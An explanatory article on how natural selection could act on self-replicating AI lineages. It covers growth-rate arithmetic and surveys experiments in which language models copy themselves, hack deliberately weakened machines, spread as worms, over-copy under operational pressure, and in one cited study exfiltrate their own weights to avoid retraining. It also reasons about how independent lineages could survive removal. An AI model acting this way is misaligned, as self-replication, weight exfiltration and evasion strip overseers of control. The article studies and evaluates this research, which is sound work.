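# How Natural Selection Could Act on Self-Replicating AI, and What Dependence on Humans Changes

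## How natural selection can act on machines

Natural selection is the process by which inherited traits become more common in a population because the individuals that carry them leave more descendants. Charles Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace described it in 1858 for plants and animals, but it does not require cells or genes. It can act on any population whose members give rise to copies that resemble them, and AI systems increasingly form such populations. A company can run thousands of copies of one model at once. Developers also alter models and copy the altered versions, some of which spread while others disappear. A small body of theory, much of it recent and unreviewed, concerns whether AI systems that can copy and maintain themselves would come to outnumber those that need people to do it, and what behaviour towards people this process would favour.

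An *instance* is one running copy of an AI system. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, a draft MIT paper by Lo and Zhao (2026), gives the example of OpenAI, which reported running roughly 10,000 agents, each an instance, at once on a single mathematical problem in September 2026. A *lineage* is a group of instances linked by copying that share inherited traits. The physicist Doyne Farmer and the lawyer Alletta Belin pointed out in an early essay, *Artificial Life* (1990, published in book form in 1991), that the ability to evolve belongs to a line of descent rather than to any single organism. If an AI instance learns a trick during one conversation and then shuts down, its lineage stays the same unless the trick reaches other copies.

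### Variation, inheritance and unequal reproduction

Evolution by natural selection requires variation among the members of a population. AI systems differ in their weights (the numbers, often billions, that training adjusts and that determine how a model responds), in the program code that connects the model to tools and memory, and in the instructions that an operator places before every conversation. Fine-tuning, or training a finished model further on new data, produces a new variant of that model. Most of this variation is deliberate, because engineers change models in the hope of improving them. Mutations in animals are accidental, but natural selection can act on either kind of variation.

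Copies must also inherit the differences. Software can do this more faithfully than biology because a computer can duplicate weights, code and instructions exactly. Distillation, in which developers train a new model on the outputs of an older one, transmits behaviour less exactly. An AI lineage can also pass on changes acquired while in use, if someone copies the fine-tuned weights rather than the original ones. Farmer and Belin call this Lamarckian, after the naturalist Lamarck, who believed that giraffes had longer-necked young because they stretched their own necks. In Farmer and Belin's version, the giraffe decides that longer necks would be useful and engineers its offspring to have them.

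Finally, some variants must leave more copies than others because of the traits in which they differ. For AI, much of the copying happens in deployment, when an operator starts enough instances of a model to meet demand. Operators give more servers to a model that customers like and switch off one that customers abandon. In Lo and Zhao's account, lineages compete in this way for computing power, capital and attention, without any system needing to intend to reproduce. But if a version spreads only because its owner happened to have more data centres, selection has not acted on its traits.

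Machines can undergo selection with or without people choosing which ones get copied. Samuel Butler argued in *Darwin Among the Machines*, an 1863 letter to a New Zealand newspaper, that usefulness to man had done for machines what natural selection does for animals and plants. Around 1867 Alfred Marshall, later a founder of neoclassical economics, imagined selection without people. In his example, a machine makes others like itself, with small accidental differences, and the descendants best suited to their surroundings find fuel most easily and stay active longest. In *Past Visions of Artificial Futures*, Taylor and Dorin quote the passage, which did not reach the scientific literature until 1994. For AI, selection by people is the *breeder scenario* and selection without them is the *ecosystem scenario*. Real systems can fall between the two, but for now people still have a large say in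 which models get copied.

### Copying alone is not evolution

A population that copies itself perfectly can multiply forever without evolving. The mathematician John von Neumann insisted on this point in the 1940s, while studying whether a machine could build another machine as complicated as itself. He set aside cases such as crystals, which also make more crystal, because he was interested in reproduction that allowed inheritable mutations, according to *From Idea to Reality*, a chapter of Taylor and Dorin's history of self-reproducing machines.

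In a 1948 lecture, *The General and Logical Theory of Automata*, von Neumann showed how a machine could build a copy of itself, complete with the instructions for building it. In his design, a constructor A builds whatever machine a set of instructions describes, using ready-made parts from a surrounding reservoir. A copier B duplicates any set of instructions. A controller C first has A build the machine, then has B copy the instructions, inserts the copy into the new machine and releases it. If the instructions describe A, B and C, the assembly builds a second A, B and C with the same instructions, so the second machine can do everything the first could. The instructions don't have to include a description of themselves, which would need its own description and so on without end, because B copies them without interpreting them.

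Von Neumann then considered what happens when the instructions change. An error in the part that describes A, B or C will usually produce a machine that cannot reproduce. But the instructions may also describe another device, F, which the machine builds along with each copy of itself. An error in the description of F changes it into a different device, F′, but the machine can still reproduce, and all its descendants build F′. The design therefore has variation and inheritance. It also has unequal reproduction if F′ helps or hinders the machine's reproduction.

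Much like von Neumann's instructions, a file of model weights is used in two ways. A computer runs the file to produce behaviour, and a copying command duplicates it without interpreting it. One large difference is that the file contains no description of the computer.

Researchers use the terms for self-replication loosely. Gershenson and Čejková (2021), in *Artificial life*, use "standard-replicator" for a machine that only copies itself and "evo-replicator" for one that also evolves. Sipper, in *Self-Replication*, similarly distinguishes replication from reproduction, but concedes that most of the literature treats the two words as synonyms. Self-replication in the plain sense requires only that a system bring about another working copy of itself that can do the same.

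Computer viruses meet that definition, but writers disagree on whether they evolve. Schmidgall (2021) says in the preprint *Self-Replicating Neural Programs* that they cannot. Farmer and Belin observed that viruses have clear lines of descent, but that programmers had made nearly all the successful changes, because random alterations almost always broke the program. Both views are right, because a virus left to itself only makes copies, whereas viruses together with the people who modify them do evolve. The same is true of an AI model if an engineering team makes every new version.

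In Schmidgall's experiment, self-copying programs began to evolve once he added random variation and a population limit. He first trained a small neural network to output the program code that had trained it. The program then wrote that code to a file and ran it, and the new program began the same training from scratch. As long as the copies were exact, the programs could reproduce for generations without changing. He then had each program produce two offspring, with random changes to the learning rate (how large a step training takes) and to the numbers of certain neurons. He also capped the population at 16, so that new programs displaced the oldest ones. Nothing scored or rewarded the programs. Over some 500 programs, the average time needed to produce a copy fell from 175 seconds to 41, because faster programs left more descendants before newer ones displaced them.

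The experiment was small, and its design nearly guaranteed the outcome. Only a handful of settings could mutate, so the programs could only become faster trainers. The mathematician Nils Aall Barricelli had met the same limit in the early 1950s, in some of the first experiments on artificial evolution. According to Taylor and Dorin, he gave plain numbers the ability to copy themselves and mutate, and complained that they would never become anything more complex than numbers. By contrast, in Tierra, a system from the early 1990s with a programming language designed to survive random changes, parasites appeared that used other programs' copying code to reproduce. The three conditions make selection possible, but how far it can go depends on what can vary.

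### Growth rates

Since selection works through unequal numbers of copies, the natural measure of success is a rate. Let *b* be the number of new copies that an average instance gives rise to per day, and *d* the number of losses per instance per day. The lineage's *growth rate* is r = b − d. If r stays constant, a lineage that starts with N(0) instances has, after t days,

N(t) = N(0) × exp(rt)

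instances, where exp is the exponential function. Dividing this formula for lineage 1 by the same formula for lineage 2 gives the ratio between them:

N₁(t) / N₂(t) = [N₁(0) / N₂(0)] × exp((r₁ − r₂)t)

The ratio therefore changes exponentially, at a speed that depends only on the difference between the growth rates. When that difference is inherited, it is the *selective advantage* of one lineage over the other.

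In a hypothetical example, each instance in lineage A produces 0.10 copies per day, and the lineage loses 0.04 per instance, so r = 0.06. Lineage B copies faster, at 0.12 per day, but loses 0.09, so r = 0.03. A starts with 10 instances and B with 1,000. Because A's r is 0.03 per day higher, its size relative to B doubles every 23 days, and after 154 days each has about 100,000 instances. A catches up despite copying more slowly because it loses a smaller fraction of its instances. After 307 days, A outnumbers B by a hundred to one. B has also grown, to ten million instances, but its share of the total has fallen.

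No real supply of computers would let a lineage grow like that for long. If a shortage lowers both growth rates by 0.08, to −0.02 and −0.05, both populations decline, but the ratio between them changes exactly as before. If the rates vary over time, the formula still holds with the average difference in place of r₁ − r₂. A shortage can change the result if it lowers one lineage's growth rate more than the other's, and each model needs an assumption about whether it does. Chance also matters when numbers are small. If A's first ten instances all run in one building, a single fire could end the lineage whatever its growth rate.

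### Four lines of dependence on humans

Dependence on humans affects these same rates, because a lineage that needs human help makes fewer copies or loses more of them if people withdraw it. Butler listed such needs in 1863. He wrote that machines would need people to help them give birth, feed them, tend them in sickness, and bury their dead or work the remains into new machines. He still expected machines to become the superior race, with people in the position of horses and dogs, and argued that the machines would treat us kindly because "their existence is as dependent upon ours as ours is upon the lower animals".

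The argument is weaker than it sounds, because people depend on sheep and also slaughter them. Butler saw this objection and replied that machines could not eat us, since they would need our services. Dependence gives a master a reason to keep a species going, but that alone is not a reason to treat any one of its members well. Butler also thought people would be indispensable only until machines developed reproductive organs of their own, and that human self-interest was pushing toward that development. His letter is partly playful, and it ends by calling for the destruction of every machine. Lo and Zhao have since modeled the conjecture formally, and their answer is conditional.

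For AI systems the dependence divides into four questions.

- **Who makes the copy?** An employee may start each new instance by hand, or write a script that starts instances whenever demand rises, or the system may obtain its own weights and launch them on another computer. With the script, people have chosen a rule and no longer choose the individual copies.
- **Who supplies the resources?** Running an instance uses computing time and electricity, and somebody pays for them.
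- **Who builds the hardware?** Chips, data centres and power stations come from long chains of factories and workers.
- **Who repairs failures?** Instances of a lineage share weights and often infrastructure, so one fault can stop many of them at once. Bringing them back is *restoration*, and at present people do much of it.

A system can be independent along one line and helpless along another, as three cases show.

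| | Makes the copy | Supplies resources | Builds the hardware | Repairs failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI model that a company offers as a service | Staff and their scripts | The company and its customers | Chip makers and builders | Mostly engineers |
| Computer virus | The virus | Owners of infected computers, unknowingly | Computer makers | Nobody, unless a programmer releases a new version |
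| Von Neumann's automaton | The automaton | The reservoir of parts; the design has no energy supply | The automaton, from ready-made parts | Nobody |

Von Neumann's machine builds its own body on paper, but it is not self-sufficient. Taylor and Dorin point out that he left out fuel, energy and any means of self-maintenance, so outside damage could easily stop it. Whether a system can do without people also depends on the time span. One that copied itself onto rented servers could do without chip makers for months, but hardly for decades, because chips wear out. Needing people does not imply slow growth, since a lineage that people want to run may grow faster than one that has to find its own computers.

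Farmer and Belin added that dependence on humans could change as the machines evolve. They predicted that within fifty to a hundred years there would be artificial organisms that humans had originally designed but that reproduced and evolved. At first people would modify the organisms' "genomes" for commercial purposes, much as carmakers revise their blueprints. Farmer and Belin described this as a symbiosis, in which one species edits another to the advantage of both. They argued that something can need human help and still be alive, since many natural organisms cannot live without others either. Later the machines could take over the editing themselves. Farmer and Belin thought this would require programs able to write other programs, which language models now do.

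Control of the genome determines only who makes and alters the copies. As examples of machines building hardware, Farmer and Belin cited a Macintosh factory that ran with almost no human labour and a NASA study of aluminium-mining machines on the Moon that would build more of their kind. However, the factory assembled components from elsewhere, and the lunar machines had not been built.

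## What AI systems still need humans for in order to be copied

AI systems need people least for the copying itself, because any program with the right permissions can duplicate a file of weights. Getting onto another computer, starting the copy there and keeping it running are harder. Since 2024, several research groups and companies have tested how much of this a language model can do on its own.

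### Copying on machines the system already controls

*Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2024) reported the first successes. The researchers, at Fudan University in Shanghai, tested two open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download: Meta's Llama 3.1, with 70 billion weights, and Alibaba's Qwen2.5, with 72 billion. They gave each model a scaffold, which is software that lets a model run commands on a computer and read the results, and told it to copy itself. According to BGR's *AI can now replicate itself*, Llama produced a separate, working copy in 5 of 10 trials and Qwen in 9 of 10. Ten trials are too few to measure these rates precisely. Llama's five successes are consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 24% to 76%.

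The models dealt with missing files and conflicting programs on their own, and restarted the computer when that helped. They didn't have to break into any system or pay for anything. In one scenario, the researchers told the model to have its copy repeat the process, and they report that this produced chains of copies. Pan and colleagues concluded that the two systems had crossed a red line, but the preprint has not been peer reviewed, and copying files on instruction mainly shows that a model can administer a computer.

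A follow-up from the same group, *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025), stresses that earlier evaluations tested only separate subtasks and found models weak at planning and persistence. In the new trials, a Qwen model with 32 billion weights, less than half the size of the earlier one, copied itself 70% of the time, again with direct access to the target machine.

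*Dive into the Agent Matrix* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) tested 21 models without instructing them to copy themselves. The models ran on a cluster, a group of machines whose management software starts and stops programs on request. In one of the two settings, each model had to keep a simulated online service fast as demand rose and fell, and could do so by starting more copies of itself. The risk report *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) uses the same kind of design, on the reasoning that a model that decides to copy itself poses a different risk from one that follows an instruction to do so.

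Claude Sonnet 4 and Qwen2.5 72B both made copies in all ten trials. Claude started the two copies the service needed each time, while Qwen started 66 in total and exceeded the need every time. Over half of the models showed a marked tendency to make too many copies under operational pressure. Models that reasoned step by step before acting were more restrained. Qwen3-32B, for example, made too many copies in 80% of trials with reasoning switched on and in 100% with it off. When the researchers forbade the models to use the cluster's resources, OpenAI's o4-mini copied itself in 20% of trials instead of 90%, but Claude Sonnet 4 still copied itself every time.

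Zhang and colleagues call the extra copies "uncontrolled self-replication", but that term is too strong. An operator who finds six extra copies on a cluster has wasted some money but can switch them off. The cluster's software did the copying, and the researchers counted the copies without measuring whether they made more. Still, the experiment shows that people can let an AI system decide when to copy itself while they continue to supply the machines.

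### Testing the steps one at a time

An AI system without a second machine to copy itself onto would first have to get one. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, built RepliBench, a set of 20 evaluations that cover obtaining a model's weights, obtaining computing power, installing a copy and keeping it in place. One task is to pass the identity checks that financial services require, and another is to buy computing time from a cloud provider.

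The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, gives results for 11 of the 20. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, and by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. The chance of self-replication could be much lower, because a system that had to complete four steps in a row, with an independent 60% chance at each, would complete all four only 13% of the time. The models did best at obtaining computing power and money, and struggled to install copies and keep access to the machines.

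Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored above 50% on 15 of RepliBench's 20 groups of tasks, but the score measures how often at least one of ten attempts succeeds. A model that succeeds on just 7% of its attempts at a task can score 50% on that task. RepliBench also doesn't test the whole replication process in a single run, so its results can't be used to determine whether a copy could copy itself again.

### Spreading to other computers

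In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) at Palisade Research, an AI safety group, tested the steps together. They set up target computers with deliberate weaknesses and no defences. A model had to gain control of a target, transfer a set of weights and a scaffold to it, and start the copy. The run succeeded if the copy answered requests. The researchers named the target in the instructions and equipped the target with GPUs, the processors on which most AI models run.

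The open-weight models copied their own weights. Qwen3.6-27B did so in 33% of runs (16 of 48), and the larger Qwen3.5-122B did so in 19% (9 of 47). Both figures exclude runs in which the model refused the task. Qwen3.5-122B refused in 77 of 124 runs, so it succeeded in 7% of all its runs.

Closed models improved fast. Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, succeeded in 6% of the runs it did not refuse, and Opus 4.6, released nine months later, succeeded in 81%. GPT-5 never succeeded, and GPT-5.4 reached 33%. But these models have no access to their own weights, so they installed Qwen's weights instead. The 81% measures how well Opus 4.6 can set up an AI model on somebody else's computer. To replicate itself, it would also have to copy its weights out of Anthropic's systems, and it might need much more specialised hardware to run them.

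Some copies also copied themselves. When Air and colleagues started further attempts from copies of Qwen3.5-122B, 9% succeeded at the second link of the chain and 6% at the third, again without refusals. The targets differed from link to link, so the decline does not show that the copies got worse. In a separate demonstration, the researchers gave Qwen3.6-27B a single instruction on a machine in Canada. It spread to the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes, with each copy starting the next, until the researchers stopped it. They report no success rate for this version.

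A worm is a program that spreads from computer to computer without human action. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026), a preprint from June, describes a worm directed by a language model that fits on a single GPU. According to the summary in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the worm copied itself to an average of 20.4 machines and reached up to seven generations in fifteen week-long experiments on an isolated network of 33 deliberately vulnerable machines.

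The newest test concerns much cheaper hardware. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, published by Anthropic on 12 October, Zhou and Freeman (2026) looked at household devices such as Android TV boxes and smart ovens. A model with 9 billion weights got an AI model running on 8 of the 9 types of hardware. Models with up to 30 billion weights could complete many of the individual steps but made mistakes when they had to do them in sequence. GLM-5.2 and stronger models completed the whole sequence in simplified tests. A Reuters report in The Straits Times, *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres*, adds that these tests left out some of the security steps.

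If small models keep improving at their historical rate, Zhou and Freeman expect them to match GLM-5.2 on this task by the end of 2026, and small replicators that carry their own weights to be possible soon after. According to the Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026), critics have objected that the controlling model ran elsewhere and that the experiments do not show self-replication. The objection is correct for any run in which the controlling model was not copied to the device, because the device could not then repeat the process. It does not affect the results on single steps, which are the basis for the forecast, and Anthropic presents the forecast as conditional.

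| | What the system had to do | Help it received | Best result | Did copies make copies? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pan and colleagues | Copy its own files and start the copy | Scaffold, instruction, access to the machine | 9 of 10 trials | Yes, when told to |
| Zhang and colleagues | Decide how many copies a service needed | Permission, and a cluster that starts copies | 10 of 10 trials | Not measured |
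| UK AI Security Institute | Separate steps | Simplified tasks | Over 60% on 11 tasks | Not tested |
| Air and colleagues | Take over a computer, install and start a copy | A named, weakened target with GPUs | 33% with its own weights | Yes, up to three links |
| *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* | Spread through a network | 33 vulnerable machines | 20.4 machines on average | Yes, up to seven generations |
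| Zhou and Freeman | Spread across household devices | Some security steps removed | Whole sequence, by GLM-5.2 and stronger | Disputed |

### Copies that must be trained

A lineage of exact copies cannot evolve, so Hintze asked whether a language model could train its offspring instead of copying itself (*Self-Replicating Language Models*, preprint, November 2026).

Like Schmidgall, Hintze began with a model that outputs the program that trained it, but his model was larger, with about 1.2 million weights. In each of three generations, 14 or 15 of the 20 programs he sampled were exact copies, and the rest had fatal errors. He then asked larger models to write such a program. Five of nine flagship models succeeded, as did two of seven open-weight models of 14 to 32 billion weights. None of the eighteen models he ran on local hardware succeeded. A flagship model that writes such a program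 has created a tiny replicator but has not copied itself.

A useful model would also have to pass on its knowledge. To do this, Hintze trained a new model on two billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of output from Qwen3-0.6B, one of the smallest models available. The training takes about two days on a rented data-centre GPU and costs $100 to $200. The offspring could output the replication program almost perfectly, but on standard tests its lead over random guessing was only about a third of its parent's. Hintze estimates that producing a population of 100 better-trained offspring on one consumer graphics card would take four and a half years.

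He also tried a method that needed less computing power, in which very small models copied their weights with random changes. At the highest rate of change, most populations died out because errors broke the copying program faster than selection could remove them. Twelve populations survived by disabling the line of code that made the changes, but they then copied themselves perfectly and stopped evolving. The populations that kept changing improved slightly at a simple task, from 50% correct to an average of 57% to 60%, and then stalled.

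A lineage that escaped human control and only duplicated its weights could therefore spread. Its instances could rewrite their own instructions or code, but the weights would stay as the developers left them. Hintze suggests, but did not test, that a model could get around this by copying its weights and then fine-tuning the copy on a body of text that it inherits and varies.

### From one copy to a lasting population

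A population grows only if each instance produces, on average, more than one successor before it is lost. At the 6% success rate that Air and colleagues found at the third link, an instance would need about 16 attempts to produce one successor. Each replication took 30 to 60 minutes, so an instance would have time for that many attempts. It would also need 16 reachable machines with suitable GPUs and weak defences. Air and colleagues did not test whether a model could find such machines, but they think finding them is probably the main obstacle outside the laboratory.

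The instance could rent a machine instead. The smaller models in the experiment need one GPU, which costs $1 to $2 an hour, or $24 to $48 a day. A thousand instances would have to find up to $48,000 a day, and keep paying after they had copied themselves.

Taking over other people's computers avoids rent, but more copies are lost because owners and security teams remove intruders. Jamieson O'Reilly, a security specialist quoted in Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine*, compared the test environments to "soft jelly" and doubted that the copies would get far in a company network with even moderate monitoring. Sending 100 gigabytes to every new machine is easy to notice. Air and colleagues answer that large transfers are routine where people run AI models, and that companies take a median of 10 days to detect an intrusion. Both points are reasonable,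 but the 10-day figure covers intrusions in general, and few intruders move that much data or occupy expensive processors that their owners want to use.

Self-replicating AI could benefit from running on household devices because nobody watches them closely and their owners pay for the electricity. But these devices are slow, and Zhou and Freeman put the doubling time of such a population at days. If it were three days, the growth rate would be 0.23 per day, and the population would stop growing once people removed an additional 23% of instances per day. That would be a large clean-up across millions of homes, with no central server to switch off, but slow growth would leave time to organise it.

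To survive, a lineage must also be able to recover from setbacks, since a single security update could shut out every copy. An adaptive system might find another way in, but none of these experiments shows a population recovering from such a setback. Air and colleagues ended their longest chain after three links, and nobody was trying to remove the copies.

The UK AI Security Institute concluded in December 2025 that models trying to replicate themselves were "currently unlikely to succeed in real-world conditions". They would have to complete the steps in sequence without detection, and success on simplified tasks does not guarantee success on the real ones. The institute also found no evidence of models trying to replicate spontaneously. They may do so in special circumstances. Air and colleagues cite an experiment by Greenblatt and colleagues in which Claude 3 Opus was trained on documents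 saying that it would be retrained to comply with harmful requests. It exfiltrated its own weights in 35% to 80% of trials, compared with 0.5% in the control condition.

Statements from late 2026 differ mainly in the size of model they address. Hintze considers the covert spread of a current large model easy to detect, while Anthropic is concerned about models small enough to run on a TV box. The two leading American developers have given replication less formal weight in their safety rules. Anthropic removed it in 2026 from the abilities that trigger its stricter safeguards, and OpenAI moved it to a research category that does not delay a release.

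### Closure and the lunar factory

Even a population of AI systems that paid for its own computing would run on machines that people had built. To stop depending on people for hardware, it would need factories that can make more factories. The share of its own parts and materials that such a factory can make is called its *closure*.

In the summer of 1980, a team NASA brought together at the University of Santa Clara designed a self-replicating factory for the Moon. NASA published the design in *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (1982). A seed of about 100 tonnes would land, set up solar power, dig and refine lunar soil, make parts from it and assemble them into more machinery, until it had built a second factory. Gershenson and Čejková call machines like this, which produce other goods as well as copies of themselves, "maker-replicators".

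The team considered three kinds of closure, which required the factory to make every part (matter), power every process (energy) and direct all of the work (information). If the factory could not direct all of the work itself, computers or people on Earth could supervise it. AI could now take over some of that supervision, but better control software would not supply missing parts. The team cited earlier studies that put matter closure at 90% to 96% for space factories that did not have to replicate. The rest, which the team called "vitamin parts", would come from Earth and include microelectronics, ball bearings and precision instruments.

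A small gap in closure can set a hard limit on growth. Take a factory with a mass of 1,000 kg that makes 96% of its own mass, so that each copy needs 40 kg of imports. If suppliers deliver 400 kg a year, the factories can build at most ten copies a year, however many factories there are. In general,

copies per year ≤ S / [(1 − c) × M]

where S is the mass of imports that arrive each year, c is closure as a fraction and M is the mass of one factory.

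Suppose each factory can build one copy a year when it has the parts, and nobody stores unused imports. The number doubles each year at first, so one factory becomes 16 after four years. Doubling again in the fifth year would take 640 kg of imports, but only 400 kg arrives, enough for ten new factories. From then on growth is linear, at ten factories a year. After ten years there are 76 factories, where full closure would have given 1,024. If each factory wears out after 20 years, the number eventually levels off at 200, because the ten built each year replace ten that wear out.

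Raising closure to 98% doubles the limit to 20 copies a year, and raising it to 99% brings the limit to 40. The limit disappears only at 100%. Growth could also stay exponential if the suppliers increased their deliveries in proportion to the number of factories, but then the suppliers would decide how fast the factories multiply.

### Chips, power and robots today

Machines that copy themselves from ready-made parts already exist. In 2005, Zykov, Lipson and colleagues at Cornell University built a robot from a few identical motorised cubes. The robot could stack more cubes into a copy of itself within minutes, but people made the cubes and placed them within its reach. The RepRap, an open-source 3D printer from the same period, prints many of its own plastic parts, but people buy its motors and electronics and assemble the printer.

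The Japanese manufacturer FANUC has long used its own robots to assemble new ones, so Gershenson and Čejková were not literally correct when they wrote in 2021 that factories where robots construct other robots had never existed outside fiction. But assembly is only one stage of a long process. FANUC's robots contain motors, bearings, metals and chips from many other plants, and people design, install and maintain the production lines.

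Chips are the hardest part to make without humans. Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes the lithography machines that print the finest patterns on the most advanced chips. Each machine has about 100,000 parts from a large network of suppliers. Chip factories also need extremely pure chemicals and engineers who keep hundreds of process steps within tight tolerances. Chips are a tiny fraction of a data centre's mass, so a factory that could make everything else could produce nearly 100% of that mass and still be unable to build a working copy.

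Electricity is less of an obstacle in the short run, because solar panels can produce power for decades without fuel. Someone still has to replace failed inverters, repair cables and keep the data centre's cooling systems working, and today people do most of this work, with help from machines and software.

If chip production stopped, an AI lineage could still grow for a time by displacing others from existing processors or by running more instances on each one. After that, copying itself faster would not help it grow, because the supply of chips would limit it, just as the 40 kg of imports limits the factory.

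## Whether self-sufficiency is a reproductive advantage

As long as people make the chips, the most an AI lineage can do for itself is start its own copies, find computing power and recover from failures. Such a lineage would only outgrow one that leaves these jobs to people if doing them itself gained it more copies than it lost.

### What independence gains and costs

The owner of a dependent lineage can end it at any time. Companies retire working models when newer ones are better or cheaper to run, and the old model's growth rate turns negative however popular it was. An independent lineage has no owner who can do this. It also needs no permission to copy itself, whereas a company can take months to approve and install new servers. This second advantage is smaller than it seems, because operators' scripts already start new instances within minutes, and the long delays come from shortages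 of money and hardware that an independent lineage would also face.

Independence matters most when people withdraw their support. If a developer goes bankrupt or a government bans its model, every instance on the developer's servers may stop within a day. Instances that pay for their own computing elsewhere can continue. This protection adds little while support lasts, so its long-run value depends on how often support fails.

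On the other hand, an independent lineage has to do work that people would otherwise do for it. Its instances must earn or steal computing time, protect their access to it, move when a server shuts down, and repair faults. Time and money spent on this upkeep are not available for making copies. Lo and Zhao include the same trade-off in their model, where a lineage can put resources into the ability to restore itself instead of into new instances.

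A lineage that becomes self-sufficient also loses human support. Customers and investors pay for a popular model's servers, and engineers maintain them. An independent instance on a rented GPU would have to earn its rent by competing with companies that sell similar work and can sign contracts and open bank accounts.

AI systems that run on computers without the owner's consent avoid paying for computing but risk being removed. *Ecology of AI Agents* (Crawley and Tanaka, 2026) lists exhausted computing budgets, lost access, detection and shutdown among the ways a population of AI agents can lose members. Detection poses little risk to a model that runs with the owner's consent. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, the philosopher Maarten Boudry argues that domestication has so far kept AI from becoming selfish. He expects security experts to track down runaway systems with the help of obedient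 ones.

The rate of removal would change over time. Boudry accepts a warning from the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels that a removal campaign that misses some copies selects for those best at evading it. But defenders also learn, and he compares the likely result to the contest between computer viruses and antivirus software, which neither side has won in decades.

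He also points out that AI systems have never evolved in the wild, whereas the virus behind the COVID-19 pandemic came from a lineage that had spread between animals for a very long time. The first independent AI lineages would therefore probably be bad at surviving on their own. But they would have one advantage over a newly escaped farm animal, because developers already train models in programming and computer security, and these skills would also help them break into computers.

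### A comparison of two lineages

A simple calculation shows how these gains and losses combine. The numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured them for real systems. Suppose people run a dependent lineage whose number of instances doubles every six months. Its growth rate is ln 2 / 6, or 0.1155 per month.

An independent lineage copies itself faster. If its instances did nothing else, each would produce 0.30 copies per month. But they spend a share of their resources on upkeep, and owners and security teams shut some of them down. With b for the copying rate, u for the share spent on upkeep and d for the loss rate, the lineage grows at

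r = b × (1 − u) − d

If upkeep takes 40%, the self-sufficient lineage makes 0.18 copies per instance per month. If it loses 0.10, it grows at 0.08, more slowly than the dependent lineage, although without upkeep it could copy itself more than twice as fast as that lineage. If it loses only 0.05, it grows at 0.13, faster than the dependent lineage.

The independent lineage gains very slowly, however. Its selective advantage is 0.13 − 0.1155, or about 0.0145 per month. If it starts with one instance for every thousand dependent ones, it will take ln 1,000 / 0.0145 months, or about 40 years, to equal their number.

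| Upkeep | Losses per month | Growth rate per month | Time to draw level from one in a thousand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.20 | −0.02 | Never; the lineage dies out |
| 40% | 0.10 | 0.08 | Never; it grows but falls behind |
| 40% | 0.05 | 0.13 | 40 years |
| 40% | 0.02 | 0.16 | 13 years |
| 20% | 0.05 | 0.19 | 8 years |

With upkeep at 40%, the independent lineage has the advantage only if its losses stay below 0.0645 per month. An operator of the dependent lineage could reverse the result by running more instances, without catching any intruders. If the dependent lineage doubled every five months instead of six, it would grow at 0.139 per month, and the independent lineage would need losses below about 0.041 per month to keep up.

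The 40-year figure is not a forecast. The dependent lineage would double about 80 times in that period, multiplying its instances by roughly 10²⁴, far more than any supply of chips could support. The figure holds only if shortages slow both lineages equally and the difference between them stays the same for four decades. Developers now replace their models every year or so, and a small advantage that starts from a tiny share would probably disappear with the next change in models, prices or security software. To become the majority while the assumptions remain plausible, an independent lineage would need a much larger advantage or a much larger initial share. Even with an initial share of one in ten, the same small advantage would take 13 years to produce a majority.

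### Lasting without winning

A lineage that grows more slowly than its competitor can still persist. At a growth rate of 0.08, the independent lineage doubles every nine months, while its size relative to the dependent one halves about every 20 months. After ten years it would be a much smaller part of the AI population but would have almost 15,000 times as many instances as at the start, if there were room for them. For anyone who has to remove these instances, their number matters far more than their share of the population.

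Crawley and Tanaka give a condition for growth that contains no rival at all. In the simplest version of their model, each instance makes one attempt to add new instances in every time interval, without help from the others. The attempt succeeds with probability q, and a success adds κ instances on average. Over the same interval, a fraction μ of the existing instances disappears. The population grows if

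κ × q > μ

If each success adds two instances and 10% of instances disappear per interval, the population grows at any success rate above 5%. At 6% it would grow by about 2% per interval, even if another lineage grew ten times as fast. Crawley and Tanaka describe the model as a toy and don't claim that it predicts real numbers.

The independent lineage also needs resources that its rival cannot take. Suppose both lineages compete for the same processors, and the shortage lowers both growth rates equally until the dependent lineage stops growing, which takes a reduction of 0.1155. The independent lineage's rate then falls from 0.08 to −0.0355, and it dies out even though no one tried to remove it. If it runs on computers that the dependent lineage does not use, such as the TV boxes that Zhou and Freeman examined, the shortage does not affect it.

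Such a niche could support rapid growth for a short time. A population that doubled every three days would grow from one instance to a million in 60 days. If only a million devices were suitable, it would then stop growing. A dependent lineage with ten million instances would have grown far more slowly during those 60 days but would have been larger throughout.

A steady loss rate also leaves out failures that strike all instances together. Lo and Zhao include these in what they call the growth floor, the long-run growth rate of a lineage that gives people nothing and receives nothing from them. They count time in cycles of training and deployment. In a normal cycle, each instance leaves m instances for the next cycle. With probability p a shared failure occurs, and then each instance leaves only h. The growth floor is

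γ = p × ln(h) + (1 − p) × ln(m)

Lo and Zhao simulate a population that grows by half in every normal cycle (m = 1.5) and has a failure in one cycle out of 20 on average. If half of the instances survive a failure without human help, γ is 0.35 and the population can grow indefinitely. If only 3 in 10,000 survive, γ is −0.02, and a lineage with no help would almost certainly decline over many cycles. This is true even though each instance leaves 1.43 instances when averaged over good and bad cycles, because that average gives great weight to lucky runs in which no failure happens. For the lineage to break even, about one instance in 2,200 would have to survive each failure.

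This may be an easy condition for software to meet. A few copies on machines with different security settings could survive an update that locks out all the others. Boudry notes that people have eradicated only one human infectious disease, smallpox, despite centuries of effort. But if every instance had the same weakness, h could be zero, and the first failure would end the lineage. Copying faster would not help, because no value of m makes up for h = 0.

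### Tierra's parasites

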